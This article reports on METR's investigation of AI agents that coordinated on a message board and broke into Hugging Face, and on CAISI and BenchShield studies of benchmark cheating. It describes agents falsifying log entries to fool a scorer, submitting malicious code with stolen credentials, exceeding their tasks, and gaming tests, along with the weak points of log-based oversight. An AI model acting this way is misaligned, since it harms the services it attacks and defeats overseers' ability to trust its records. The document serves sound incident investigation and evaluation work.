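The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR reconstructed them from moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example in a reply from a web server. If entries $a$ and $b$ have known times, the estimated time of entry $k$ between them is

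$$t_k=t_a+\frac{k-a}{b-a}(t_b-t_a)$$

The formula assumes that every entry takes equally long. Suppose an agent sees the clock at 12:00 and again 60 entries later, at 13:00. The formula puts the first entry after noon at 12:01, but if that entry was a command that ran for 50 minutes, the result arrived at 12:50.

To check the method, METR hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. However, known times tend to cluster, so most of the hidden ones had close neighbours. The worst estimate was about nine hours off. Such errors have little effect on a graph of activity per hour but can reverse the order of two events. In one case, an agent seemed to have tampered with its record before the message board existed. METR now thinks this was a mistake in the timing, the order of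 entries or the classification.

At least 96 transcripts, just over 7%, contain entries that agents had falsified, so an entry in these logs may describe something that did not happen. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and it found no agent that had successfully rewritten earlier entries. METR could not rule out subtler falsification, though it would have expected to see some intermediate cases if that had occurred. The search also missed some known falsified entries, including those of the agent that founded the message board.

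When the agents planned these changes, they discussed deceiving the scorer, not people. They falsified records because they thought a good score depended on those records, so grading agents on their transcripts may give them a reason to tamper with those too. The agents showed no interest in altering their recorded reasoning, so investigators could compare it with the falsified entries, but many public archives don't include agents' reasoning.

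Agents could have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on July 20, because OpenAI has said that they had gained administrator rights on the computers hosting it by July 19. METR saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and it thinks major changes are unlikely. But it had no transcripts from after July 13, so it could not check whether anyone altered the board after that date.

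Hugging Face's logs provide a partial check on the transcripts. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face's account of when it cut off the agents also matches the transcripts. These logs did not pass through OpenAI, though the agents had broken into some of the systems the logs cover.

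### AI systems as readers of evidence

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so METR had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol read them, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. These agents ran twelve searches over the full set for behaviours such as deceiving people or helping other agents, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

They made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took some time to notice both mistakes. A search for deception did not pick up the falsified entries, so METR added a separate search for tampering on its last visit. The classifier was also so bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to alter logs that METR combined the two categories.

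The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description. The first reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second reader to review the case, it replied that the first reader may have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the submission.

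METR warns that its account may therefore be too charitable to the agents or make them look better organised than they were. It spot-checked the analysis, but many passages made little sense without long stretches of context. The investigators didn't have time to read much of the final analysis for three of the twelve searches. They believe a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation by hand in six days.

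GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. METR noticed no case of the model lying in its analysis, but isn't confident it would have caught a lie. Critics pointed out that this method would fail when an investigation matters most, which is when the models are colluding against their developer. Using models from another developer to read the transcripts would make collusion less likely. Investigators could also plant known events in some transcripts to measure how many the readers miss, although this would not show how a reader treats evidence against its own model.

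Agreement between several AI readers isn't enough to settle what happened. Pilditch and colleagues point out that models can agree on a wrong label, and that an analyst's choices of model, rubric and unit of analysis can each change the findings.

### Scope, redaction and independence

OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13 and to seven agreed questions. These covered which models were involved, what their instructions were, what they did and how they reasoned, whether they collaborated or hid their actions, and whether the benchmark contributed. Questions outside the scope included whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training produced it, and whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Later intrusions into OpenAI's own systems were also out of scope.

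OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR's private version had more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI redacted part of the method for estimating how much activity the resets had erased, so outsiders cannot check that part. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

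Some critics argued that a report is not independent if the company under investigation can edit it and decide whether to invite the investigators back. Others thought METR should have withdrawn when it could not examine the events leading up to the attack. Defenders replied that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back with more data or time, and that a limited outside report was better than having only the company's own account.

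METR took no payment beyond the free credits and stands by its conclusions. However, it acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and redaction decisions. The restrictions give more reason to doubt that the report is complete than to doubt its account of the events it documents.

### What these transcripts can support

There is strong evidence that agents communicated, found credentials and broke into Hugging Face, because the message board, the transcripts and Hugging Face's account support one another on these main events. The transcripts are also good evidence of how these agents reasoned at the time, because METR had their raw reasoning. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, often because they thought it would help other agents.

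Claims that something rarely happened depend more on how reliably the AI readers find cases. A search for agents that thought of alerting a human found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone. If the readers missed half of such cases, the true number would be about twice as high. That would still be small among 1,300 transcripts, but it would be less certain that no agent acted on the idea.

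The investigation does not show how common such behaviour is among all runs. Every transcript came from a search for the message board or the intrusion, so it missed agents involved in neither. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board (58%) attacked Hugging Face, but that rate covers only agents that had already found an unauthorised way to communicate. Counting every ExploitGym run would give a rate only for that week of ExploitGym, which had many impossible tasks.

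The attackers also influenced one another, so for estimating how often such attacks occur, the 700 agents are closer to a single case than to 700 independent observations. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it. Most of them had an attack to join only because one agent had found a way in and another had posted instructions.

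The transcripts also do not establish the cause. Impossible tasks plausibly made the agents more likely to cheat, but testing that would require running the same models on similar tasks that they could solve. METR could not run HPIM, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

### Whether a cheat changed the score

Even an accurate and complete transcript may not show whether an attempt to cheat worked. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, had this problem when it searched its old evaluation logs for cheating. Hamin and Edelman define cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the task is meant to measure and how it is implemented, in a way that undermines the measurement.

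Agents successfully cheated in at least 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, mostly by looking up answers online. The rate was at least 4.8% in an internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents have to exploit known software flaws. There, agents crashed the target server with floods of data instead of using the flaw.

Agents gamed the tests in 0.2% of SWE-bench Verified logs. All five cases came from o4-mini, whose rate was 1% over 498 runs. The pooled 0.2% rate therefore depends on which models CAISI had tested for other reasons.

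Attempts were much more common than successes. All 14 models that CAISI checked on Cybench guessed an answer at least once, and none guessed correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, some agents edited the tests, but the grader restores the original tests before scoring. Someone who saw an agent edit a test and then pass could easily mistake the edit for the cause.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a review in which three models scored each transcript for cheating and people then checked every successful case. The models also had trouble determining from the transcript whether an agent had solved its task, and they often mislabeled legitimate solutions as cheating. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the models became more reliable when CAISI added the original score and the intended solution.

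These labels would be poor evidence that an agent had disobeyed anyone. CAISI's Cybench instructions did not forbid agents to look up answers, and NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, uses a definition of cheating that also covers behavior that breaks no explicit rule.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study, of 456 transcripts selected from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks. Human annotators found cheating in 314 of the transcripts (69%). Because these were selected, the figure does not estimate how common cheating was across all the runs. The runs' ordinary records were enough to link the cheating to the score for "almost no attempt".

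In one task, an agent had to write a program that makes a simulated robot walk, jump and run. The program it submitted also made the robot almost massless, so that nearly any movement would pass. The transcript shows the agent writing the file it was asked to write, but the program would change the robot only when the grader ran it, after the agent's last action. Another agent used an unprotected service to put its answer in a folder it had no permission to write to, but the grader rejected the answer and the agent scored zero.

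BenchShield adds records from the system running the evaluation to the transcript, such as what reached the grader and where the score came from. In a test on 144 runs, it gave a verdict on 126 and was right about 121 of them (96%). A language model given only the task, the transcript and the outcome was right 36% of the time on a different sample.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that transcripts alone contain too little information to detect cheating reliably. Missing information would explain accuracy near 50%, but the model did much worse, wrongly flagging 62.5% of the honest runs and missing 65% of the cheating runs. It may have been using a different definition of cheating. BenchShield's runs also included replays of known exploits and of the benchmarks' own solutions, which may have been easier to judge. The case for the extra records is strongest for events during grading, which an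 agent's transcript cannot contain.

### What logs would have to record

The gaps in these investigations suggest what developers should save before an incident happens.

| What an investigator needs to know | What to record |
|---|---|
| Which agents ran | Every run launched, with its model, task, instructions and settings |
| What an agent did, and when | Each action and result, with a time from a clock the agent cannot change |
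| Whether part of a run is missing | Numbered entries, resets, and the reason the run ended |
| Whether an entry is true | A second record of actions and results, made outside the agent's reach |
| How agents influenced one another | Who wrote and read each shared file or message |
| Whether a cheat changed the score | The grader's version, inputs and output, and the source of the final score |
| Whether anyone changed the files later | Protected copies, and a history of access to them |

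A list of all runs is the easiest record to keep, and it would give the total needed to calculate what share of runs were suspicious, which a search for suspicious transcripts leaves out. Recording why each run ended would also have helped, because many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at the same moment on July 12 and METR does not know why.

To make later changes detectable, a developer can compute a short digital fingerprint of each entry $e_i$ together with the previous fingerprint:

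$$h_i=H(h_{i-1},e_i)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, which gives a different result if its input changes. Altering one entry changes every fingerprint after it, so an investigator can detect the alteration by comparing the last fingerprint with a copy stored elsewhere. But if an agent falsifies an entry before the system records it, the fingerprints will still match.

BenchShield saves its evidence in a sealed bundle that others can check again without rerunning the agent. However, its record of what the agent did comes from the stream of tool calls, and it cannot observe those actions independently. It also relies on the computer running the evaluation and the software isolating the agent being trustworthy. Detecting a false entry in the record requires a separate source, such as the network's traffic logs or the records of the service that received a request.

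Investigators also need to preserve their own work. Pilditch and colleagues recommend keeping the transcripts, the rules for selecting them, the rubrics and settings of the AI readers, the analysis code and the stored results. Others can then examine the original labels, which running the same reader again may not reproduce.

Investigators cannot answer every question from transcripts alone. METR wants them to be able to run the models involved, recreate similar situations, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder. Developers who shut a model down after an incident would therefore need to keep a secure copy that investigators can run, along with the test environment.
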